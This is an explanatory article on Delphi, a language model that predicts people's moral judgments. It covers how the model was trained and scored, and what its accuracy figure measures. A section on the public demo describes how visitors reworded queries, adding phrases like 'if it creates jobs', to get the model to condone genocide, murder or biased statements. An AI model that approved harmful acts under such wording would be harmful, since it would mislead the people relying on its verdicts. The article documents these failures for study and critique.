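# Delphi and the studies comparing language models' moral judgments with people's

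## What it means for a machine to match people's moral judgments

Delphi is a language model that predicts people's moral judgments of everyday situations. The Allen Institute for AI put it online in October 2021. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues report in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025) that Delphi's verdicts matched those of paid online annotators about 93 percent of the time on examples new to the model. However, Delphi also judged genocide "okay" if it created jobs.

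These two facts are compatible because the score describes how Delphi did on one pool of examples, labeled by one group of people, whereas visitors to the website could type anything. Researchers have since used other measures to look for the same kind of match in general-purpose models such as GPT-4o, which were not built specifically to give moral verdicts. How much a match means depends a good deal on whose judgments the researchers used and how they measured agreement.

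### Crowd labels and held-out tests

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, that learns from a mass of text to predict words from the words around them. It picks up a lot about how people write about right and wrong, but it doesn't reliably give verdicts. Researchers therefore train it further on labeled examples, which is called fine-tuning. Each example pairs a situation, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", with the answer the model should give, "it's bad". The training program compares the model's own answer with this label and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the label a more likely output. After many thousands of rounds, the model gives verdicts like those in the labels, even on situations that weren't in the examples, without anyone having to write moral rules into it.

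The labels mostly come from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks through online marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. A crowd label is the moral verdict that one or more of these workers attach to an example. Much of Delphi's training material came from Social Chemistry, a collection based on situations from places like the advice column *Dear Abby* and the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong. Crowdworkers read the situations and wrote rules of thumb, each joining a judgment to an action. In "It's rude to run the blender at five in the morning", for example, the label is "It's rude". In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) used labels like this one unchanged.

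When several annotators judge the same item, researchers often keep the majority's verdict. Jiang and colleagues did this when they had three crowdworkers check each written answer in a sample from Delphi. Voting helps guard against one careless worker, but it discards information about disagreement, because a two-to-one verdict is recorded the same way as a unanimous one. The majority's verdict also reflects the particular group of people asked, which in Delphi's case consisted mainly of educated white Americans.

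The researchers used about 83 percent of Delphi's roughly 1.67 million labeled examples for training and some 8 percent for validation, which helped them decide when to stop training. They kept the remaining 140,000 or so as a held-out test. A model with as many adjustable numbers as Delphi could memorize its training examples and learn nothing that carries over to others. If it had only memorized them, it would do badly on the held-out examples.

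The held-out examples, however, come from the same source as the training examples. Similar people wrote them about similar situations, so the score predicts how well the model will do on more examples of that kind. It is a poor guide to how the model will handle what strangers type into a public website. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that cost-benefit questions such as "mass genocide for greater good" were under-represented in their data. The score also weights all errors equally, so an error about blenders counts as much as one about genocide. A prejudice that the annotators share is even harder to detect, because it appears in both the training and test examples, and a model that has learned it scores higher as a result.

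### Describing what people think and saying what they should do

Descriptive claims are about what people believe is right or wrong, while prescriptive claims are about what is right or wrong, or what someone should do. "Most Americans think it rude to run a blender at five in the morning" is descriptive, and a survey could refute it. "You shouldn't run the blender at five in the morning" is prescriptive. A survey would be relevant to that claim, because the neighbors' annoyance is most of the reason not to do it, but would not settle it.

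A model's agreement with crowd labels is evidence for descriptive claims about what people think, most directly about what the annotators think. Delphi's makers, Jiang and colleagues, accept this, writing, "We are not trying to develop a prescriptive morality." They took their method from the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed collecting many people's judgments of many cases and looking for patterns in them. Rawls and some others have held that such a description can lead to prescriptive conclusions, but Jiang and colleagues think that step needs further arguments, which their paper does not supply. In practice, though, someone who reads "it's rude" on a screen cannot tell from the words whether they are a prediction of people's opinion or a moral ruling.

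Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that Delphi models common moral intuitions well but lacks the deeper competence that ethical reasoning needs. They define moral competence as the ability to identify and weigh the considerations that bear on a case, rather than just produce acceptable verdicts. They compare Delphi to a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. Such a system would reproduce people's common mistakes along with their correct answers, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, and this would not amount to mathematical competence.

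The analogy supports that point but is weaker if extended. Anyone can divide six by a half and see, without taking a poll, that division sometimes makes a number larger. Philosophers disagree about whether ethics has any comparable check. If it has none, an accurate picture of what people think may be about as close to moral knowledge as a machine, or anybody, can get. Jiang and colleagues rely on something like this when they argue that their method has value either way. In their view, if objective moral truths exist, refining common moral sense may converge on them, and if morality is a human construct, the method yields a representative picture of what people share. Even on that generous view, quick verdicts from paid annotators would still need refining.

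### Settled and contested cases

A settled case is a moral question that nearly everyone answers the same way. Almost all people would say, for example, that it is wrong to drive a friend to the airport while drunk. A contested case is one on which informed people remain divided, such as whether to lie to protect a loved one's feelings. Two people can agree on every fact of that situation and still disagree about how much honesty matters compared with kindness.

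The mix of cases in a test matters more than its size. ETHICS, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) that supplied little more than one percent of Delphi's examples, was deliberately designed to exclude scenarios that divide people, such as mercy killing and capital punishment. This is reasonable for a test that needs clear answers, but a model could get every question right without being tested on any moral question that people argue about. Social Chemistry, which supplied nearly nine-tenths of the examples, is less clear-cut, as its use of "Am I the Asshole?" would suggest. Even so, the model received each example with only one verdict and no record of how many people would have given another.

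When people disagree about a case, it is unclear what it means for a model to agree with them. Suppose that 55 out of 100 people think a certain white lie is acceptable and 45 do not. A model that outputs "acceptable" matches the majority label and gets full marks, but it also contradicts 45 people, the fewest that any single verdict could. A score of 100 percent on a test full of such cases would show that the model can identify the majority view, which is useful to know about public opinion but gives the minority no reason to change their minds.

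### Three measures of a match

The simplest measure is agreement with crowd labels, the share of cases in which the model gives the same verdict as the annotators. Delphi's headline score is a measure of this kind.

Other studies measure how well a model's ratings correlate with people's average ratings. People rate a list of actions on a scale, say from 1 for very wrong to 9 for very right, and the researchers average the ratings for each action. They then calculate the correlation between those averages and the model's own ratings, to see whether the model rates as worse the actions that people, on average, rate as worse. The correlation ranges from -1 to 1, where 1 means that the two sets of ratings rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 means that they have no straight-line relation.

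A model's ratings can correlate highly with people's even when their verdicts differ. Suppose people's average ratings for four actions are 1, 2, 4 and 7, and the model's are 3, 4, 6 and 9, on a scale where 5 is the midpoint and higher ratings mean more acceptable. The correlation is exactly 1 because the model's rating is always two points higher, but people rate the third action as wrong and the model rates it as acceptable. Averages also hide disagreement among people. An average of 5 could come from a hundred people who all gave a 5, or from fifty who gave a 1 and fifty who gave a 9. Only the second case is contested, but a correlation with the averages treats both the same.

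Blind ratings compare pieces of writing, rather than verdicts, to find out whether readers think a machine's moral writing is as good as a person's. Judges rate the quality of moral advice or explanations without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote them. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed judges two unsigned passages side by side and varied which one was on the left. The judges chose between them, or stated no preference, on questions such as which writer was more virtuous and which answer they agreed with more.

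Hiding the author keeps prejudice for or against machines out of the result, but it doesn't reveal whether the judges were responding to the reasoning or the prose. A good rating also doesn't imply agreement, since a reader can find an answer thoughtful and well put and still reject its conclusion. So a model could do very well in blind ratings and only moderately on crowd labels, or the other way round, without either result casting doubt on the other.

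### The Moral Turing Test

The idea behind blind ratings dates to 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test for machine intelligence. A judge puts written questions to a computer and a person, and the computer passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. In 2000 the philosopher Colin Allen and colleagues applied the test to morality in *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent*. They suggested that a Moral Turing Test might get around people's disagreement about which ethical standards a machine should meet. It would limit the conversation to moral questions and measure only whether judges could pick out the machine. They also considered a variant in which judges read descriptions of what the person and the machine had done, with every clue to identity removed.

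Allen and colleagues themselves noted that a machine might fail this test because its answers were morally better than the person's. If the person's answers are sometimes petty or self-serving and the machine's never are, judges will soon learn to recognize the machine. To pass, it would have to copy the person's lapses. They therefore suggested a comparative Moral Turing Test, in which judges decide whether one of the two is less moral than the other. The machine passes if they do not judge it less moral than the person. Aharoni and colleagues later ran modified forms of both tests on GPT-4.

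The comparative version of the test deals with the problem of a machine that answers too well. It does less to avoid the moral disagreement that Allen and colleagues hoped to get around, because the judges themselves may disagree. They share a standard on settled cases, but when they compare two answers about a white lie, some will mark down the answer that others admire, so the result depends partly on who the judges are. A test of moral conversation also doesn't measure conduct. A person without scruples can learn what to say about right and wrong, and the test would not detect this in a machine either. Philosophers still debate the subject. Bohn defended the test in *The Moral Turing Test* and published a further reply in its defense in 2025.

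Anyone can check a model's answer to a settled moral question, such as whether it is wrong to drive drunk, but few people need advice on those. They might want advice on contested questions, which have no agreed answer to check against, so any trust in the model there has to be based on how it does elsewhere. Matching people on settled questions is some reason for that trust if the model weighs considerations in a way that would also work on harder cases, but very little reason if it has mostly learned which phrases annotators tend to call rude. A high score on any of the three measures doesn't show which of these the model is doing.

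## How Delphi was trained and what its 92.8% score measures

Delphi learned from a collection of labeled examples called the Commonsense Norm Bank. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Delphi*, describe how they built it from datasets that earlier projects had paid crowdworkers to produce. They revised this preprint in 2022 and published a journal version in 2025, and the headline score changed across these versions. The figure now usually quoted, 92.8 percent, was measured on examples from the same collection.

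### The Norm Bank

Four datasets supply nearly all of the Norm Bank. Jiang and colleagues included several differently worded versions of each item, so the bank has far more examples than situations that people judged. The last column below estimates the number of separate items by dividing the number of examples by the number of versions.

| Source | What the crowdworkers did | Examples | Versions of each item | Separate items |
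|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Wrote rules of thumb about everyday situations | 1,449,134 | 6 | about 240,000 |
| Moral Stories | Wrote a moral and an immoral action for a short story | 144,000 | 6 | 24,000 |
| Social Bias Frames | Marked online posts as offensive or harmless | 28,242 | 2 | about 14,000 |
| ETHICS | Wrote and labeled short, clear-cut scenarios | 20,948 | 2 | about 10,500 |

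Delphi also trained on 28,296 examples from a dataset called Scruples, each requiring it to choose the more acceptable of two actions. The later versions of the score exclude these examples because Delphi's makers do not intend it for comparing actions.

Each rule of thumb in Social Chemistry also has a label that classes the action as good, bad or discretionary (up to the individual). Jiang and colleagues used the action as the question, the worker's phrase ("it's rude") as the written answer and the label as the class. The other datasets had only two classes, so the researchers mostly filled in the written answers from lists of stock phrases.

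Moral Stories began with norms taken from Social Chemistry. For each norm, a crowdworker wrote a story in which one action follows the norm and another breaks it. Each action's label depends on whether the writer was asked to make it follow the norm or break it. In one story, Mike has failed a big test and goes to a boxing gym to hit the heavy bags, which is labeled "It's fine".

The researchers converted rules into questions and answers. For example, the rule that it's okay to change plans if there's a good reason became four examples. One is the action on its own, and another is the question "Can I change plans if there's a good reason?" The other two add the situation that prompted the rule, in which someone is annoyed by a sudden change of plans. All four have the answer "It's okay" and belong to what the researchers call free-form mode, where Delphi has to produce its own judgment.

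In yes/no mode, Delphi receives a whole moral statement and agrees or disagrees with it. For example, "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" is paired with the answer "Yes, it's ok". The researchers used a largely automatic procedure to reverse each rule, so "It's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend" is paired with "No, it's ok". They also varied the grammar ("eating pizza", "ate pizza") to make the model less sensitive to exact wording.

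This rewording helps a model handle the many ways people phrase things, but it adds no moral opinions. If the division in the table is right, the 1.7 million judgments come from about 290,000 separate items.

### The annotators

Only 137 crowdworkers produced Social Chemistry, by far the largest source of Delphi's training data, writing an average of more than 2,000 rules each. Of these workers, 89 percent were white and 7 percent were Black. About 44 percent had a bachelor's degree, and another 36 percent had some college education or an associate's degree. Ninety-four percent had spent at least ten years in the United States.

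The people who worked on Moral Stories were 77 percent white and nearly all in the United States, and those who worked on Social Bias Frames were 82 percent white. The ETHICS paper does not report who its annotators were.

### Rawls's 1951 procedure

Jiang and colleagues justify learning from crowdworkers with Rawls's "decision procedure for ethics", which looks for patterns in many people's judgments. As they describe it, the procedure would bring out the patterns people share and filter out individual quirks and biases. A theorist would then state the patterns as general principles, which Rawls called explications, and extend them to new situations. Rawls never carried this out, but cognitive scientists tried small versions in the laboratory about fifty years later. Jiang and colleagues see Delphi as a much larger version that uses a neural network to find the patterns.

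They had two reasons for preferring this to programming in moral rules. First, AI systems were bad at applying abstract rules to particular situations. For example, "it's wrong to lie" and "it's wrong to hurt your loved ones" both apply to a white lie, but a machine can't work out from those rules how much weight to give each. Second, people have not agreed on general moral principles, so scientists who picked some and built them in would be imposing their own values.

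This second argument has limits, because choosing the examples also means choosing values. Jiang and colleagues included Social Bias Frames to make Delphi less racist and sexist, and they concede in the journal paper that some value-laden choices were unavoidable. It is also hard to see how 137 people, most of them similar in background, could cancel out each other's biases as Rawls's procedure requires.

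Delphi also leaves out the step where the theorist writes down principles. Any patterns it found are spread over 11 billion numbers, so nobody can pick out a principle and judge it mistaken. Rawls came to think that shared judgments were not enough, and in 1971 he argued that ethics has to "work from both ends", using principles of justice to correct common opinion as well as drawing them from it. Jiang and colleagues agree and describe Delphi as only the first half of that project.

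### From T5 to Delphi

Delphi began as T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion adjustable numbers that performs every task by turning one piece of text into another. An earlier project had fine-tuned T5-11B on six sets of common-sense questions to make a model called UNICORN. Jiang and colleagues built Delphi from UNICORN because moral verdicts often depend on ordinary facts. For example, you have to know what electricity does to see what is wrong with asking a child to touch an electric socket with a coin. Starting from UNICORN made little difference, though. A version trained directly from T5-11B scored 93.3 percent on one of the main measures, compared with 93.5 percent for Delphi.

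The final fine-tuning on the Norm Bank took about three days on Google's specialized chips. It adjusted the model 400,000 times, using 16 examples each time.

Delphi's output has two parts, a class and a short phrase. In free-form mode, the class is 1 for good, 0 for discretionary or -1 for bad. For example, "mowing the lawn late at night" gets -1 and "It's rude". In yes/no mode, the class is agree or disagree, and the phrase for "Women cannot be scientists" might be "No, women can". The two parts can contradict each other. Delphi classed "wearing a pajama to a pajama party" as bad but gave the phrase "It's expected".

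### Where the 92.8 percent comes from

Delphi has two modes and two-part answers, so it can be scored in several ways. These are the revised preprint's main results, in percent, for the validation examples and the held-out test.

| Measure | Validation set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form, three classes, scored automatically | 80.4 | 79.6 |
| Free-form, two classes, scored automatically | 93.5 | 92.7 |
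| Free-form, written answers, judged by people | 91.2 | 91.1 |
| Yes/no, two classes, scored automatically | 98.0 | 98.1 |
| Yes/no, written answers, judged by people | 94.3 | 94.8 |
| Overall | 92.8 | 93.0 |

The overall figure is the plain average of the two scores based on human judgments. For those scores, three crowdworkers voted on whether each of Delphi's written answers to a random sample of 1,000 examples was plausible.

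A plain average gives the yes/no answers half the weight, although they make up less than a third of the test examples. They are also easier to get right. Few people would write "It is rude to protect the feelings of others", so a model can probably spot many of the reversed statements because they sound odd.

The published accounts of the figure differ slightly. The headline figure in the first version of the preprint was 92.1 percent, the human-judged score for free-form answers alone. The revised version reports 92.8 percent on the validation set and 93.0 percent on the test set. Jiang and colleagues repeat the 92.8 percent figure in the journal paper, but they attribute the sample to the test set in one caption and the main results to the validation set in another. The discrepancy matters little, since the margin of error for a sample of 1,000 is about one and a half percentage points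 either way.

More importantly, the journal paper describes the grading in two different ways. Its opening pages say that Delphi's predictions "match the judgement labels annotated by crowdworkers" 92.8 percent of the time. But according to its methods section, the graders judged whether an answer was plausible, and an answer can be plausible without matching the label.

After seeing 30 examples, GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gave free-form answers that pointed in the same direction as the crowd label 78.8 percent of the time, but the graders accepted 83.9 percent of its answers. Some of the extra answers may just have used phrases that the automatic scoring didn't recognize, but others probably contradicted the label and still seemed reasonable to the graders.

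By contrast, about 94.6 percent of Delphi's free-form answers pointed in the same direction as the label, but the graders accepted only 91.2 percent, so they must have rejected some answers that agreed with the original annotators. The preprint's results table doesn't include a figure for how often the graders would have accepted the original labels themselves. If that figure were also about 93 percent, Delphi would already be as good as the test could show.

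### What merging the classes does

The biggest jump in the results, from 80.4 to 93.5 percent, came when Jiang and colleagues merged "good" and "discretionary" into a single positive class and recounted, without changing the model. They did this because the boundary between the two is often unclear. Eating apples is good, for example, but it would be odd to mark Delphi wrong for treating it as a matter of choice.

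An invented example with 100 situations shows the effect. Each row is a crowd label, and the columns show how many times the model gave each answer.

| Crowd label | Model: good | Model: discretionary | Model: bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 17 | 8 | 1 |
| Discretionary | 6 | 32 | 2 |
| Bad | 0 | 3 | 31 |

With three classes, the model is right in 17 + 32 + 31 = 80 cases. Merging the good and discretionary classes raises this to 94 without changing any of the model's answers, because the 8 good actions it called discretionary and the 6 discretionary actions it called good now count as right.

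Merging the classes also makes guessing easier. A program that always gave the most common answer would score 40.6 percent on the real free-form data with three classes and 66.1 percent with two. Even so, Delphi closes more of the gap between that score and a perfect one with two classes (about four-fifths) than with three (about two-thirds). So it is better at telling bad actions from the rest than at telling good actions from optional ones.

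Two classes may be enough for a filter that is supposed to catch bad behavior. But the merger removes the distinction between what people ought to do and what they merely may do, which matters to someone wondering whether they ought to lend a brother money.

The 92.8 percent score comes from people judging Delphi's written answers directly, not from this merger. Their judgments may be just as lenient, however, because a grader could easily find both "it's good" and "it's okay" plausible for the same action.

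### How much the training data added

Jiang and colleagues also tested how much of the Norm Bank a model needs. According to the revised preprint, they used T5-large for this experiment, a much smaller model than Delphi. Its accuracy was 86.9 percent with 0.1 percent of the training data, or about 1,400 examples, and 93.2 percent with all 1.39 million. Delphi's own automatic scores on the free-form test examples were 92.7 percent for the merged classes and 93.9 percent for the direction of the written answers.

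A model that reaches 86.9 percent accuracy after 1,400 examples can't have learned most of its morality from them. It must have learned a great deal from ordinary text beforehand, and the examples mainly taught it what kind of answer to give. The rest of the data still cut the errors roughly in half, from 13.1 to 6.8 percent.

The kind of example also mattered. The researchers trained one model only on simple situations without context, such as "speaking", and another on a mixture that included situations like "speaking loudly in a library". The model trained on the mixture was 89.7 percent accurate and the other was 87.1 percent accurate, even though the mixed set was seven times smaller. Training on nearly 100,000 examples without context was hardly more useful than training on 1,400 varied ones.

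### Comparisons with GPT models

Jiang and colleagues compared Delphi with the general-purpose models of the time. These are the overall scores they report.

| Model | Examples shown in the prompt | Score (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | none, but trained on the Norm Bank | 92.8 |
| GPT-3 | 30 | 82.8 |
| GPT-4 | none | 79.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | none | 79.4 |
| GPT-3 | none | 60.2 |

GPT-3's score of 60.2 percent without examples is not comparable with Delphi's score. It is the average of two scores computed without human graders, 52.3 percent on free-form questions and 68.1 percent on yes/no questions. The researchers attached each possible label to the situation and took the one to which GPT-3 assigned the highest probability, instead of asking it for a written answer. On the free-form questions, GPT-3 did worse than a program that always answers "positive", which suggests that the method was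 a poor test of what GPT-3 had learned.

GPT-3 with 30 examples also scored higher than GPT-4 with none, although GPT-4 was far more capable. If the two scores are comparable, a good part of Delphi's lead probably comes from familiarity with the annotators' habits, such as which everyday actions they call good.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that size and general alignment training are not enough for a model to fully predict people's moral judgments. Their results show that training on a group's labels helps a model predict more labels of the same kind, but they are weaker evidence that GPT-4 understood less about morality than Delphi did. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the comparison is historical.

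### The 259 hand-made situations

In one test, Jiang and colleagues used 259 situations from outside the Norm Bank, which they created by taking simple actions and changing the context step by step. Delphi's answer to cleaning a toilet bowl with a wedding dress was "It's disgusting". When the dress came from a failed marriage, the answer became "It's unusual", and the class changed from bad to discretionary. GPT-3 more often gave the same verdict when the context grew more complicated.

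Delphi got 88.7 percent of these situations right. GPT-3 got 72.6 percent with 30 examples and 75.4 percent with three. The researchers report a 16.1-point lead for Delphi based on GPT-3's lower score, but the lead over the higher score is 13.3 points. Jiang and colleagues add in the journal paper that when extra context changed people's judgments, Delphi's always moved in the same direction. When they also considered the size of the change, the agreement was 74.5 percent.

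This is better evidence of general ability than the headline score, because Delphi had not been trained on situations from this set. But the test was small, and the researchers wrote it themselves. In many of the published examples, the added detail also makes the answer obvious. For example, few people would object to mowing the lawn at night if you live in the middle of nowhere.

### Why the score says little about contested cases

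Most of the Norm Bank, including the test examples, is clear-cut, like the part drawn from ETHICS. Moral Stories required its writers to produce one action that follows a norm and one that breaks it, which left little room for actions that people would argue about. The situations in Social Chemistry are often real quarrels, but the workers chose which rules to write, and people asked for a rule of thumb tend to write one they feel sure of.

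Some contested questions got in anyway. One example is whether it is ethical not to tell your boyfriend everything. Delphi's answer was "It's okay" and GPT-3's was "It's not good", and plenty of people would agree with each.

If graders accept only answers they agree with, Delphi could not have scored 92.8 percent on a test with many questions that closely divide people. When a question divides people 55 to 45, two or more of three randomly chosen graders will accept the majority's answer only about 57 percent of the time. Even if Delphi always gave that answer, and all its answers to other questions passed, at most about one question in six could have been that divisive. There could have been more if the graders were lenient, but then opposite answers to the same question might both have passed.

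Jiang and colleagues later tested Delphi on difficult queries that the public had typed into its website. Five annotators judged each query, and the researchers reported the unanimous cases separately from those on which the annotators disagreed. The 92.8 percent score has no such breakdown, so it doesn't show how Delphi did on the questions that divided people.

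## Delphi's errors and biases on questions outside its test set

The Allen Institute (AI2) opened Delphi's public website on October 14, 2021, the day it released the first paper. AI2 (2021) reported in its December newsletter that the site had received millions of inputs in its first few weeks. According to Jiang and colleagues, the total had passed four million by July 2022. Many visitors were trying to get Delphi to make mistakes, and they soon succeeded.

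### The public demo

Within days of Delphi's release, people were posting its worst answers on Twitter. IFLScience's *Ethical AI trained to offer moral advice* reported that Delphi rated being white as more acceptable than being Black. In one Twitter thread, a user added "if it creates jobs" to a series of terrible acts, and TechRadar's *AI chatbot justifies sacrificing colonists to create a biological weapon* took its headline from one of the results. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures, includes The Verge's *The AI oracle of Delphi uses the problems of Reddit* (2021) in its entry on Delphi's racially biased answers.

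Delphi gave firm but conflicting answers about abortion. Asked whether the user should have an abortion, it replied "Delphi says: you should", according to The New York Times' *Can a machine learn morality?* (2021). But news reports quoted an early version as answering "It's murder" to the words "Aborting a baby". A later version, 1.0.4, answered "It's acceptable" to the same words, according to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* by Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022). None of these answers indicated that people disagree about abortion. The paper cites a 2021 poll in which 59 percent of Americans wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases and 39 percent wanted it to be illegal.

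The institute responded by changing "Delphi says" to "Delphi speculates" and describing the site as a research prototype for modeling people's judgments. It also warned that the outputs "should not be used for advice for humans". Colin Allen, one of the philosophers who proposed the Moral Turing Test, and Brett Karlan reported for the Carnegie Council, an ethics organization, that the first disclaimer appeared within days and that visitors soon had to tick three boxes accepting terms and conditions before they could ask anything. By January 2022, each answer carried a note, quoted in Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* (2022), saying that Delphi had extrapolated it from a survey of US crowdworkers. The institute also took down the feature that compared two actions, which may well have produced the answer about being white or Black. According to GeekWire's *Teaching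 artificial intelligence right from wrong*, it began changing how it reviews public demos before release.

Delphi's researchers admitted in a blog post that they had not expected people to try so hard to expose its limits. Allen and Karlan thought the researchers should have expected it, since Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay within 24 hours over racist and sexist tweets. Allen and Karlan were more worried about visitors who were not trying to break Delphi, who might never come across its flaws and so might give its verdicts too much authority.

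### Kinds of error

Many of the errors came from details that should have made no difference. Delphi called killing a bear to save a child okay and killing a bear to please a child wrong, but describing the animal as "an ugly bear" also changed the verdict. Version 1.0 gave a negative verdict on violently mashing potatoes to feed one's children. In October 2021 Janelle Shane collected more of these errors in *Stealing a giraffe from the zoo?*, a post on AI Weirdness, her blog about AI mistakes. Another user had found that adding "without apologizing" made Delphi call almost any act rude, including sitting in a chair and standing perfectly still.

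Shane guessed that people mention not apologizing only when someone expected an apology. The crowdworkers who wrote Delphi's training examples likewise had little reason to include a detail unless it affected the judgment, so a model trained on those examples could easily learn to treat every detail as if it mattered.

Delphi had similar trouble with numbers. It gave different verdicts on drumming at 12:15 and drumming at 12:30. When Allen and Karlan asked about spending money on Christmas presents for one's own children, Delphi called $15 reasonable, $15,000 okay, $15 million okay and $15 billion wasteful. The verdicts get no more favorable as the sum rises, but most people would object before it reached the billions.

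Delphi also reversed some verdicts when a question included a pleasant-sounding condition that should have barely mattered. Adding "if it creates jobs" reversed its verdict on genocide, and Shane reports that "if I really want to" made it condone all sorts of crimes, including murder. In everyday rules of thumb, an "if" clause often supplies an excuse, as in the training example about changing plans if there's a good reason. Delphi seems to have learned that a pleasant condition makes an action more acceptable, but not how to compare the sizes of the benefit and the harm.

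Delphi also changed its verdict on torturing a cat when the user added "if others don't see it". Torture harms the cat whether or not anyone else sees it, unlike many minor faults, such as bad table manners, which are harmless when nobody is there to be bothered by them.

Jiang and colleagues also list idioms as a weakness, although Delphi got some right, rating "hitting the hay" as good and "hitting the roof" as bad. Words with both a moral and a non-moral sense were another problem. When Jim Davies, the cognitive scientist who wrote the article in Nautilus, entered "getting a fecal transplant", an effective medical treatment, Delphi answered "It's disgusting". It answered "Do something disgusting" with "It's wrong". Together, the two answers imply that a useful treatment is wrong, though someone could reasonably agree that it is disgusting.

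Delphi was unreliable on the customs of other cultures. It correctly described greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it also described eating with the left hand as normal in India and Sri Lanka, where many people consider it unclean. It also treated religions unevenly. Davies found that it rated telling a Christian that God does not exist as "okay" but telling a Muslim the same thing as "wrong".

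### How a high score and these answers can both be real

Delphi scored 92.8 percent on its test, so it got 7.2 percent of the answers wrong. At that rate, four million queries would produce about 288,000 wrong answers even if visitors had asked questions like those in the test, and screenshots of a few dozen would be enough to make Delphi notorious.

But the visitors' questions did not resemble those in the test set. Fraser and colleagues note that the original Delphi's accuracy fell to 84.3 percent on a harder set of examples from outside the training sources, even with the "good" and "discretionary" classes merged. At that rate, Delphi would make about 628,000 errors in four million queries.

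People looking for failures also keep rewording a question until they get a bad answer, whereas a test uses each question only once. If each wording had an independent 7.2 percent chance of failing, someone who tried 20 would have about a 78 percent chance of getting at least one bad answer. The real chance was probably higher, because people copied tricks that had worked for others.

The screenshots show something the score leaves out, which is that Delphi could answer ordinary questions well and still give absurd answers to questions any adult would find easier. If a person gives sensible answers to thousands of questions about roommates and weddings, we can safely assume that they won't approve of genocide for the sake of jobs, but we can't assume this about Delphi. The screenshots don't show how often Delphi was wrong, and they don't discredit the score.

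### The human-rights probe

Jiang and colleagues wanted to measure prejudice more systematically than a collection of screenshots could. They took 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, such as "{identity} have the right to equal pay", and filled the blank with each of 213 identities in 12 categories, which gave 8,094 statements. Delphi should agree with most of these, because they affirm a right, but disagree with those that describe a violation, such as "{identity} are held in slavery and servitude".

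Delphi gave the wrong response to about 105 of the statements (1.3 percent). Jiang and colleagues' results show that these errors were very unevenly spread.

| Category | Failures (percent) | Examples of identities affected |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 6.07 | poor, homeless, lower-class, wealthy people |
| Continent or region of origin | 2.96 | people from the Middle East, Africa, Central America |
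| Country of origin | 1.81 | people from North Korea, Iran, China |
| Politics | 1.05 | libertarians, Republicans |
| Nationality | 0.97 | foreign, Cuban, American people |
| Race and ethnicity | 0.63 | Black, Native American, Indigenous people |
| Disability | 0.39 | non-disabled people, people of short stature |
| Religion | 0.22 | Protestants |
| Appearance | 0.20 | beautiful people |
| Gender, sexual orientation, personality | 0 | none |

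Delphi also made errors about some privileged groups, though less often than about marginalized ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people seldom mention that someone is wealthy or able-bodied except to criticize privilege, so the words may have acquired negative connotations.

The probe assumes that everyone should have every right in the Declaration and that any disagreement from the model is evidence of bias. Few readers will dispute the first assumption, but the second is more doubtful because the statements are ambiguous. "Poor people have the right to own property" can be read as a moral claim or as a description of how things are. A model's disagreement with a similar statement about people from North Korea may reflect the fact that the government there denies them the right.

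Jiang and colleagues tested this by changing the statements to say that people *should* have each right. The failure rate fell to 0.2 percent, about 16 of 8,094 statements. Most of the original failures therefore depended on wording that left unclear whether the statement was about the world as it is or as it ought to be. The remaining failures, which are harder to excuse, still affected groups such as homeless people and people from North Korea. The researchers attributed this to prejudices in the training data.

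A low failure rate on this probe is also weak evidence that Delphi is unbiased, because a program could pass most of it by agreeing with every sentence containing "have the right to". Delphi made no errors on gender in the probe, but Allen and Karlan report that visitors could easily get sexist answers from the demo. The probe repeats 38 formal sentences with different nouns, and prejudice often appears only in less formal language. For example, one query that the researchers later used for retraining was about "black people walking towards you at night".

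### Which moral theory Delphi's answers fit

Fraser and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada used psychologists' questionnaires to find out which general principles Delphi had learned, rather than whether its answers were correct. They reasoned that it must have learned some if it could judge new situations.

The first questionnaire uses 44 statements about what makes an action right or wrong to measure how much weight a person gives to autonomy (individual rights and freedoms), community (duties and hierarchy) and divinity (religion and purity). People answer on a seven-point scale, but Delphi could only output 1, 0 or -1. Fraser and colleagues therefore turned each statement into ten prompts, such as "An action can never be wrong if it is a religious tradition". Each response earned one point if it fitted the principle and half a point if it was neutral, so each statement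 received a score out of ten.

The second questionnaire covers five "moral foundations": care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. It includes 15 concrete opinions, such as pride in one's country's history, and Delphi agreed with all of them. To compare Delphi's support for each foundation, the researchers had to add mildly opposing statements ("I am rarely proud of my country's history") and measure how consistently Delphi rejected them.

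The third is about utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that does the most good. Its nine statements measure two separate beliefs. Impartial beneficence is the belief that everyone's welfare matters equally, and instrumental harm is the belief that hurting some people can be justified if it helps more.

Delphi ranked autonomy first, then divinity, then community. Among the moral foundations, it ranked care and fairness highest and loyalty lowest. It accepted only half of the utilitarian outlook, agreeing with every statement of impartial beneficence but with none in favor of instrumental harm. It called it wrong to torture an innocent person to stop a deadly bomb, but gave not torturing the person only a neutral "It's expected".

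Earlier research on people found this profile to be typical of young, liberal, well-educated Westerners. Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi's judgments reflect those of the kind of people who labeled its data. This is plausible, but nobody recorded the annotators' politics, so the researchers infer a liberal leaning from surveys of Mechanical Turk workers in general.

They then tested whether the profile could predict Delphi's verdicts on short stories that psychologists have used with people. The results were mixed.

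| Stories | What the profile predicts | Delphi's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Pull a switch so that a runaway streetcar kills one worker and not five | Wrong | "It's ok" |
| Push a large man off a bridge to stop the streetcar | Wrong | "It's not ok" |
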